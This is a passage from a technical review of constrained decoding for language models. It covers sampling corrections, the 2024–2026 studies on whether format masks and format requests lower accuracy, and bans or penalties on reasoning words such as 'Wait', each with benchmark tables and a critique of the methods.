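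For long texts, the weights can differ so much that one text outweighs all the others, and the effort spent on the rest is wasted. Sequential Monte Carlo, which *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) applied to language models, reduces this waste by comparing the texts while they are still incomplete:

1. Start several copies of the text, called particles. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses ten.
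2. Add one token to each particle with local masking.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the feasible mass at that step.
4. When the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of particles in proportion to them, so that some disappear and others get copied.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all the texts are complete.

With ten particles, the decoder generates about ten times as much text. The method also can't recover a good beginning that no particle contains or that it dropped too early.

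Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, works on one complete text at a time. In its simplest form, the decoder writes a valid text with local masking, writes another as a proposed replacement, and compares their weights. It always accepts a replacement with a higher weight. Otherwise, the probability of accepting it is the new weight divided by the old one. In the two-letter example, the decoder accepts a change from BA to AB half the time and a change from AB to BA every time. This offsets the excess of AB among the proposals, so in the long run each text appears equally often. Like ASAp, MCMC starts from local masking and improves with each new text. In a small comparison by Özgü and colleagues, MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid text as their own method, which runs at about the speed of masking.

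Results for sequential Monte Carlo are mixed. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) tested it in *GrammarRL* with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. One task was to turn English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language. Another was to list the people, places and organizations in a text. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and wrongly listed names.

| Method | Generation cost | Glosses (BLEU) | Names (F1) |
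|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with a mask | 1 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Beam of 3 with a mask | About 3 | 38.0 | 58.6 |
| Importance sampling, 10 texts | About 10 | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | About 10 | 23.6 | 57.8 |
| GrammarRL | 1, after training | 55.4 | 57.7 |

Sequential Monte Carlo was much better than greedy masking at listing names but much worse at writing glosses. Beam search with a narrow beam beat it on both tasks with a third of the compute. However, these versions of Sequential Monte Carlo both corrected for the mask and scored each text on how faithful it was to the source, so a poor choice of score could explain the result for glosses.

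GrammarRL, the method in the last row, changes the model itself. During training, the model generates several outputs under the mask. An output earns a high reward if the original model assigns it a high probability without the mask and can reconstruct the input from it. After training, greedy decoding with a mask takes the same amount of computation as before. Tuccio and colleagues report an average gain of 9.8 points over greedy decoding without this training, across three tasks and three model sizes. At 8 billion parameters, however, beam search without this training scored higher at listing names, 85.7 to 78.7. Each new grammar also requires retraining.

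### Learning the correction in advance

Özgü and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small model to estimate future validity. Their method, SHIM, published in August 2026, relies on the parser that already computes the mask:

1. Draw 1,000 texts from the language model without a constraint.
2. Run the parser over each text and record, at every token, where the parser is in the grammar and how much of the current symbol is complete.
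3. Label all the tokens in a text according to whether the finished text was valid.
4. Train a small model to predict that label from the parser's position and the next token.
5. During decoding, add the logarithm of the predicted probability to the logit of each allowed token.

Training takes at most five minutes per grammar, and the mask still guarantees a valid output. They tested the method with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The simplest version that uses all this information, a logistic regression, came closer than plain masking to the conditional distribution on 12 of the 14. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. They suggest it is faster than masking because it avoids long detours that a mask can force. They limited ASAp to 100 texts per grammar because of the computation it requires, and it was further from the conditional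 distribution than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars.

The correction is less reliable on database queries. Özgü and colleagues tested only four, and the logistic regression improved on masking for three. Masking was better on the fourth, which combined two tables, perhaps because the parser's position doesn't record which columns belong to which table. The researchers measured closeness to the conditional distribution and speed, but not whether the formulas and queries were correct.

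SHIM also needs some valid texts among its 1,000 training samples. If the unconstrained model almost never satisfies the grammar, as Qwen3-8B almost never did with balanced brackets, every label is "invalid" and SHIM has nothing to learn from. A developer could first improve the prompt until some outputs are valid.

### Writing a draft first

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes raising the feasible mass, whereas the other methods accept that it is low and try to correct for it. In draft-conditioned decoding, the model first answers without any constraint, then writes the final answer under the mask with this draft added to the prompt. With a worked solution in its context, the model is more likely to open a JSON object next, so the mask removes less probability. In the earlier toy equation, where masking alone gave 27, the draft led to the correct answer, 14.

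On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with answers in JSON, the gain was largest for the smallest models:

| Model size | Mask only | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| 3 billion | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| 7 billion | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| 14 billion | 86.4% | 95.2% |

The model needs an additional pass to write the draft, which can be much longer than the final answer. Spending extra computation on more masked answers helped less. Averaged over the models, a majority vote among 13 masked answers was right 73% of the time, compared with 78% for a single draft followed by a single masked answer.

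It is less clear that the higher feasible mass explains the gain. The draft also gives the model room to work through the problem, which the toy example's JSON format lacked, and some of the improvement probably comes from that. The mask can't correct a wrong answer in the draft, so the error may reappear in valid JSON.

For banned words and letters, an unconstrained draft could make the problem worse. All 25 of Mistral-7B's unconstrained texts apparently contained the vowel they were supposed to avoid. A model with such a text in its context is more likely to repeat the same words, so the mask would have to remove more probability than without the draft.

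## Whether format constraints lower accuracy, 2024–2026

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether answers in a fixed format are less accurate. A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and also turns on a decoding mask, and either step could make the answers worse. Much of the disagreement came from experiments that changed the prompt and the decoder together.

### The dispute of 2024

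In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues compared free text with JSON requested in the prompt and with JSON mode, an API setting meant to produce valid JSON. They intended each JSON answer to have a reasoning field and a result field. Two of their tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" should give "NRDN".

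| Model and task | Free text | JSON by prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |

"Let Me Speak Freely?" (2024) concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally do more harm. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every JSON-mode response. It therefore had to answer before reasoning, which probably explains much of its collapse in accuracy on the Last Letter task. With GPT-4o mini and a full schema, accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K and rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on Last Letter.

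JSON mode also improved some classification results. Gemini's accuracy at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9%. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps here by narrowing the possible answers.

Later that year, Kurt replied for the company behind Outlines in *Say What You Mean*, pointing out that the prompts weren't equivalent. The free-text prompt described how to present the answer, but a JSON-mode prompt from the recorded data only told the model "You must use the tool", without mentioning JSON, the fields or the name of any tool.

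Kurt wrote a new prompt for LLaMA 3 8B that described the JSON object and included a worked example. On Last Letter, the model scored 73% with this prompt alone and 77% with the same prompt and a mask. This is good evidence that the original prompt caused the original result of 7.6%. It is weaker evidence that masks improve accuracy, because the four-point gain is only six of the test's 150 questions. The mask also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which can correct some errors by itself. Both runs asked for JSON, so the comparison can't show whether asking for it lowers accuracy.

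The scoring was also a problem. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from each output. Kurt rescored one set of their recorded free-text outputs and got 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude's extraction and 61% with looser patterns. The choice of parser changed the score by up to 26 percentage points, more than many of the effects in dispute.

Castillo (2024) found the rebuttal very compelling but still thought that structured output could lower LLM performance (*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*).

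### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using Outlines to enforce JSON. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were further trained to follow instructions. The table shows results on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage.

| Model family | Base, free text | Base, JSON mask | Tuned, free text | Tuned, JSON mask |
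|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Phi-3 | – | – | 72.8% | 63.2% |

All six instruction-tuned models lost accuracy. Schall and de Melo write that base models "often benefit", but only two of the five did here. They suggest that the format conflicts with what models learn in instruction tuning but gives base models some guidance. The effects were smaller for most models on multiple-choice tests.

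Part of the loss on SQuAD may come from the scoring, which counts an output as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere. A free-text reply of up to 64 tokens can quote a long stretch of the passage and include the answer by luck, while a JSON field tends to hold a shorter answer. The researchers also chose the best prompt separately for each model, task and decoding method, so their comparison again changed both the prompt and the decoding method.

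### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*The Format Tax*, April 2026) made the most thorough attempt to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with a grammar mask. They gave each model the same questions in three ways: with a free-text prompt, with a prompt that requested a format, and with that prompt plus a grammar mask. The difference in accuracy between the first two measures the effect of the request, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the mask.

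The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The formats were JSON, XML (which marks each part of a text with tags), Markdown (a light notation for headings and lists) and LaTeX (a typesetting language common in mathematics). Each format had a place for reasoning before the answer. The researchers accepted a correct answer even if the output broke the format, so a missing bracket didn't count as a reasoning error.

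This gave 72 combinations of model, task and format. The request, the mask or both had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them. The request had a significant effect in 36 and the mask in 15, but the mask was the sole cause in only three. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, averaged over all the prompts tested, while average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy with free text was 61.5%.

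Lee and colleagues conclude that the prompt is the main cause and that better decoders can therefore recover only a small part of the loss. The averages support this, but the mask did considerably more harm in one important case, mathematics in JSON. These are the changes in accuracy compared with free text, averaged over three versions of the prompt:

| Model | Request only | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|
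| Qwen3 32B | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Average | −6.6 | −11.0 |

Here the mask accounts for about 40% of the total loss. Backslashes may be one reason. Models often write mathematics in LaTeX, where a square root is \sqrt, but a JSON string requires two backslashes there. If the model writes only one, the mask forbids the "s", and the model has to write something else. In other cases the mask helped. With it, Nemotron's loss on mathematics in LaTeX shrank from 24.7 points to 4.2.

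Asking for a format probably lowers accuracy by changing how much the model writes. Of about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% were shorter in the required format than in free text, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often when the length changed most, in more than 40% of cases at the extremes. Some of these reversals are due to chance, because the researchers drew one sample per question at a temperature of 1, and a second free-text run would also have changed some answers. Most of the accuracy loss remained when the researchers added examples and a description of the grammar to the prompt.

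Asking for LaTeX also made writing worse. Another language model, GPT-5.2, graded essays and similar texts by five models, and the scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points when the prompt required LaTeX. Removing the LaTeX commands before grading hardly changed the drop, so the markup alone doesn't explain it.

### Closed models

Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when Lee and colleagues requested a format. The table gives the average change across the three reasoning tasks. The Claude and Grok APIs supported masks only for JSON.

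| Model | Request only | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON) |

In one of the large gains, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose 13.5 points when the prompt asked for JSON, apparently because the template led it to work through the clues more reliably. The results show that a format request doesn't have to lower accuracy, but outsiders can't tell what made these models resistant because the companies keep their training methods secret.

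GPT-5.4 nano is also the clearest case of harm from a mask. With a JSON mask, it did about as well as in free text. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59.4 points with an XML mask and by 28.7 with a LaTeX mask. Without a mask, the same prompts lowered its accuracy by less than three points. Under the mask, the model stopped doing the calculation and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With an identical XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output in JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other grammars.

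### Small models and long schemas

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The main test, published in May 2026, gave 1,000 short problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters.

| Measure | JSON by prompt | JSON mask |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is correct and usable by a program | 12.0% | 11.0% |
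| Output matches the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program that accepts only valid JSON would have received almost as many correct answers with the mask as without it. But it would also have accepted many more wrong answers, because nearly every wrong output was valid JSON with the mask, while many were malformed without it.

The schema allowed only an answer. On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3% with the mask. Without it, only a third of outputs matched the schema. The models may have been writing out their working first, which the mask prevented. Only SmolLM2 became more accurate with the mask. Accuracy fell even in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, from 39.0% to 23.7%.

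In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into JSON objects with fields such as the date, start time and duration. All the outputs matched the schema with or without the mask, but the mask lowered the share of correct outputs from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

A mask alone seems unlikely to have caused the drop of 43.5 points. A mask changes an output only when the model would have written something forbidden, and in 200 unmasked runs the model never broke the schema. With the same prompt, a mask that blocked only schema violations should have changed almost nothing. Perhaps the decoder also enforced a fixed field order or particular spacing, which the schema doesn't require. The masked and unmasked runs may also have differed in some other way, since the prompt template that Ray prints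 doesn't name the required fields, yet every unmasked output used them correctly. The test still illustrates how a valid object can contain a wrong value, but the drop isn't a reliable estimate of the harm from masking.

In *Capacity, Not Format* (June 2026), Fan asked whether format prompts lower accuracy only because they are longer and more demanding. Fan wrote a long JSON prompt that required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, explain its approach, check each step and then answer. A matching prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy on 100 hard competition problems.

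| Model | Short prompt, prose | Long prompt, prose | Long prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The longer prompt lowered the two weaker models' scores by 8 or 9 points, and JSON lowered them by another 19 to 28. Fan's explanation is that a model close to its limits can't solve the problem and manage a complicated format at once.

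For Haiku, however, the main cause was the length limit. About half of its JSON answers hit the maximum of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy rose to 84.0%, less than five points below free text. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly helped, so the competition for capacity is a more plausible explanation for that model.

Both models did about as well in JSON as in free text when the schema had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy for Haiku, since they used simple schemas and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

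It is less certain that Sonnet is unaffected. When Fan repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service.

Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. The model solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining these results with a similar drop on GPQA made the difference statistically significant, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the data, and the difference was no longer significant when a third benchmark was added. None of Fan's tests used a grammar mask, so they measure the effects of requesting a format and of the API's own settings.

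### The proof of October 2026

*Constrained Decoding* proves that under certain conditions a mask can't make a correct answer less likely. Suppose the model has already received the prompt x and written its reasoning R, and neither will change. The mask applies only to the final answer. If Y is the correct answer, with T tokens, the earlier formula for local masking gives

P_mask(Y | x, R) = P(Y | x, R) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

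Here each α is the feasible mass at one step. It can't exceed 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability of Y. The probability rises if the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step along the correct answer. The proof holds only if the constraint permits the correct answer.

The result also holds for greedy decoding. If the decoder would write the correct answer without a mask, each token of that answer is the most probable at its step. The mask allows all of these tokens, so the decoder still picks them.

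An experiment that meets these conditions agrees with the proof. Six Qwen models solved Last Letter problems in free text, and a second model extracted the answers from that text, once with a mask and once without. The mask raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". A mask that required exactly four letters produced "oyaa".

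When LLaMA 3 8B reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON, enforcing only the JSON format left its accuracy at 53.6%. Also requiring the answer to have four letters raised accuracy to 71.0%, so the gain came from a rule about the answer's content.

The formula also applies to wrong answers that the mask allows, and some of them can gain far more probability than the correct one. In the earlier PyTorch example, the mask barely raised the probability of the correct function but made a wrong one, matrix_power, the most likely. The proof holds in this case, but the user may still be worse off, because the nonexistent function that the mask blocked would have caused an obvious error.

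The proof also assumes that only one string counts as correct. Suppose the answer to a problem is 28 dollars, and the format allows only digits:

| Answer | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| $28 (right, but forbidden) | 50% | 0% |
| 28 (right and allowed) | 5% | 10% |
| 30 (wrong but allowed) | 45% | 90% |

The mask raises accuracy from 5% to 10% if the user accepts only digits, but lowers it from 55% to 10% if a person reads the answers and accepts either form.

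*Constrained Decoding* counts a correct answer as wrong if it doesn't fit the required format, which explains some of the largest gains it reports. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when a mask enforced it, but only 0.2% of the unmasked outputs passed the parser. The paper reports that models often put correct JSON inside a Markdown code block or after free text, and it counted both as failures. This scoring is reasonable for a program that would reject such output, but it measures format compliance more than reasoning.

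One of the paper's own experiments tested a mask that excluded the usual wording of correct answers. Four Qwen models were prompted to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, with the largest drop, from 92.6% to 83.4%, for Qwen3 4B, even though every review still had a suitable label.

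The proof also doesn't cover a mask that applies while the model is still reasoning. Such a mask can change the reasoning, and a correct answer that was likely after the original reasoning may be unlikely after the new reasoning. *Constrained Decoding* acknowledges that accuracy can then rise or fall. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues applied the mask to the reasoning field as well as the answer, so their average loss of 1.6 points doesn't contradict the proof.

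### Reasoning first, formatting second

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before applying the format. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on their six open models. In the two-pass method, the model answers in free text and then converts that answer into the required format. In the thinking method, it reasons in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer.

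| Method | Average change from formatting in one pass | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | +6.8 points | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Thinking | +9.2 points | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 |

After the reasoning is complete, the model mostly has to copy the answer. The answer is already in the context, so the model gives it a high probability, which leaves few points where the mask could change the output. The format also can't shorten the reasoning. In the thinking runs, less than 3% of the sentences in the scratchpad mentioned the format, and the model wrote longer scratchpads for the same questions whether or not it had to format the answer. Two passes with a mask on the final answer also come close to the conditions of the October 2026 proof, because the reasoning is fixed before the mask applies.

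Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. With two passes, Qwen3 8B scored about seven points higher on GPQA than it did in free text alone, so the second pass did more than undo the harm from formatting. It may have let the model complete or correct its answer. Thinking didn't help with writing tasks, and two passes recovered only part of the lost quality there.

Other studies also found that accuracy recovered when models reasoned before formatting. In Fan's tests, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0% (89.0% in free text) and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7% (59.6% in free text). In a smaller test by Ray, four small models scored 26.8% when they had to answer directly in a schema and 40.7% when they solved the problem first. Tam and colleagues had already found in 2024 that answering first and converting the answer to the required format afterward did nearly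 as well as free text. Draft-conditioned decoding uses the same principle.

A second pass adds delay and roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Constrained Decoding* also tests a single-pass method. The model reasons in free text, and when it is about to end its reply, the decoder turns on the mask and makes it write the answer in JSON. This added fewer than 15 tokens. On GSM8K, it matched or beat the other two masked methods (two passes and reasoning inside JSON) for all nine models.

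An even simpler option is to put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. Adding one reasoning field to an answer-only schema raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Fan's competition problems from 17.0% to 58.7%, about the same as in free text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results in 2024 showed that the order of the fields matters.

Developers may not notice that function calling, in which a model passes structured arguments to another program, can stop the model from writing out its reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call, it wrote only the arguments and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text. When the function call was optional, the model mostly answered in text and solved 57%.

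### When a constraint rejects valid programs

JSON and XML only change how an answer looks, while constraints on program code are often meant to prevent errors, so Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to code constraints. A decoder for code has to determine whether an unfinished program can still become a valid one. This is difficult for a practical programming language, so decoders either accept some invalid programs or reject some valid ones.

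Cesario (2026), in *Language Models Need Some Space*, finds that a decoder that rejects too many valid programs can make a model considerably worse at writing code that does what the user wants. Cesario attributes this to a mismatch between the programming language as the model has learned it and the smaller language the decoder accepts.

Suppose a model is asked to add up the prices in a list and gives a probability of 0.9 to a compact one-line expression. The expression is correct, but the decoder forbids it because its checker can't analyze it. The model now has to write something it gave a low probability, such as a loop, and may make a mistake that it wouldn't have made in its usual style. As with the forbidden "$28", a correct output is still allowed, but the model gives more probability to wrong ones. The prompt also doesn't mention the restriction unless the developer lists the forbidden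 constructions.

A more permissive decoder would avoid this and leave the remaining errors for a compiler or a test to catch. Cesario argues that decoders should still exclude every invalid program, and proposes bringing the model and the accepted language closer together. Developers could rewrite the training programs in a more uniform style, design languages that offer fewer ways to write the same thing, or change the model's architecture. Rewriting the training data or changing the architecture would require retraining, which constrained decoding is supposed to make unnecessary.

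## Constraints on written reasoning, 2025–2026

A reasoning model's answer depends on the working that it writes first. If R is one possible working, the probability of an answer Y to a prompt x is

P(Y | x) = Σ_R P(R | x) × P(Y | x, R)

where the sum runs over all possible workings. A mask on the final answer changes only the second factor. A mask on the working changes the first, so the model may reach a different answer and not just word it differently.

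In 2025, several teams constrained models' written reasoning, hoping to make it shorter or better. Most tested on GPQA's science questions and on competition mathematics from MATH500, AMC and AIME, the hardest of the three. One year of AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the score in a single run.

### Banning "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" and then check a result or try another method. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested whether models need these words. They compiled a list of such words from 32 runs of the open model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. The list includes "wait", "check" and "verify", but also everyday words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any". Their method, NoWait, bans every token that contains a listed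 word, except accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over five runs. Developers trained the first three models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The others are distilled models, which learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
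|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.3 | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +6.0 | −0.7 | +3.3 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 | +2.0 | −2.2 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.8 | −5.3 | −16.7 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.0 | −4.7 | −14.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.8 | −4.7 | −13.3 | +22.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Nano 8B | +0.5 | −8.7 | −11.3 | −11.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.0 | −8.0 | −8.7 | −8.2 |

For the first three models, the ban shortened outputs on the mathematics tests by 13% to 31% with little effect on accuracy. Two points on AIME is only three answers out of 150. The distilled models did about as well as before on AMC but much worse on AIME 2025, the hardest test in the table for most of them. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the written reasoning they imitated, which the ban disrupts. These models are also mostly smaller, but size can't fully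 explain the drop, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost almost no accuracy with 14 billion parameters, about the same as Qwen3-14B.

On GPQA, accuracy fell by about 5 to 11 points for five of the six models in the table, including Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 76.3%, above Qwen3-32B's unconstrained score. The paper doesn't explain this rise, which may be an error. Accuracy also fell for both vision models on all four image tests, by 0.1 to 7.3 points.

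The models often expressed what the ban had blocked in another form. Qwen3-32B wrote "Hold on", "BUT hold on" and "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH", probably by assembling the capitalized words from smaller tokens. QvQ-72B-Preview, one of the vision models, switched languages in the middle of English sentences, writing 任何 for "any", 另一个 for "another" and the Spanish "otros" for "other".

In one algebra problem, the unconstrained Qwen3-32B derived the same result five times. Under the ban, it still checked its solution in both equations and confirmed it with a second method, then stopped. This supports the claim that much of the checking is redundant. However, the experiment doesn't show how well the model would do without self-correction, because the model still corrected itself using different words.

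Shorter written reasoning can also omit the argument for an answer. QvQ-72B-Preview was given a video of a pendulum and asked how the pendulum's energy changes when the experimenter adds an object. Without the ban, it wrote 2,119 tokens and settled on an argument from conservation of energy. With the ban, it wrote 445 tokens, in which it described the video, praised it as well structured, and gave the same answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues present the shorter output as more direct reasoning, but it contains no argument for the answer.

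*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a shorter list of banned words on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled model. The ban shortened outputs by about a third. The paper reports that average accuracy rose by 0.1 points, but its scores for the six tests average 41.5% without the ban and 40.9% with it. Accuracy rose on two tests and fell on four, by less than two points each time.

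That is a much smaller loss than the other distilled models had, perhaps because of the length limit. Ding and colleagues stopped every output at 8,192 tokens, and the unconstrained model averaged about 7,400 on AIME 2024, so it must often have hit that limit. The ban let more answers finish, which may have hidden some of the harm to the reasoning. Wang, Feng and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens.

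### Blocking the end of the working

A reasoning model marks the end of its working with an end-of-thinking token. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked this token to make a model think longer. Each time the model produced the token, the decoder removed it and, in most versions, wrote "Wait" in its place. In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

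"s1: Simple test-time scaling" introduces s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google model. The paper also reports a test that blocks the end-of-thinking token without adding "Wait", so the effect of the block can be separated from the effect of the word.

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
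| Token blocked twice | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Blocked twice, "Alternatively" added | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Blocked twice, "Hmm" added | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Blocked twice, "Wait" added | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Blocking the end-of-thinking token without adding "Wait" reduced the number of correct answers by 14 on MATH500 and five on GPQA. This is probably because a model that has finished reasoning gives almost all its probability to that token, so masking it leaves only very unlikely tokens. Adding "Wait" gives the model a familiar way to continue, but the gains over no intervention are small, with one more correct answer on AIME and four more on GPQA.

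Blocking the end-of-thinking token more often raised accuracy on AIME to 56.7%, but the gains levelled off at six blocks. Muennighoff and colleagues report that blocking it too often can send the model into repetitive loops instead of further reasoning. They suggest frequency penalties as a remedy, but Ginart and colleagues tested these and found that they severely damaged long reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a milder version of the method that inserts "wait" at most once.

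The opposite constraint, forcing an end to thinking, can help a model that is stuck in a loop. When Muennighoff and colleagues stopped s1-32B's thinking after about 30,000 tokens, its GPQA score rose from 56.6% to 57.6%, because it could still give its best guess when stuck.

### Penalizing changes of approach

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, argue that reasoning models give up on good ideas too early, which they call underthinking. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview began with an approach that could have solved the problem, then moved through 24 others over about 7,270 more tokens and finally guessed. Their remedy is a temporary logit penalty on words such as "alternatively":

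new logit = old logit − α, for switching words in the first β tokens of a line of thought

With α set to 3 and β to 600, the penalty divides the odds of a switching word by about 20 and ends after 600 tokens. The model can still change its approach during the penalty if a switching word was likely enough beforehand. The accuracies below are averages over 32 runs, and the last two columns give the number of switching words per output.

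| Model and test | Accuracy without penalty | With penalty | Switching words without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

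Accuracy rose in every row, and the models mostly kept working on the same approach instead of switching. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 942 tokens between switching words, up from 580. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea had little effect on switching and lowered its accuracy to 72.4%.

The table gives less support to the explanation. Accuracy rose most, by 5.8 points, where the number of switching words fell least, by 14%. On GPQA, the number of switching words fell by 65% and accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

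The evidence for underthinking is also weaker than it looks. Wang, Liu and colleagues used two other language models to judge each line of thought, and report that over 70% of wrong outputs contained at least one correct line. In a check, the judging models wrongly marked about 18% of incorrect lines as correct. If these errors were independent, an output with ten incorrect lines would have an 87% chance of having at least one marked as correct.

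### Whether the banned words are waste

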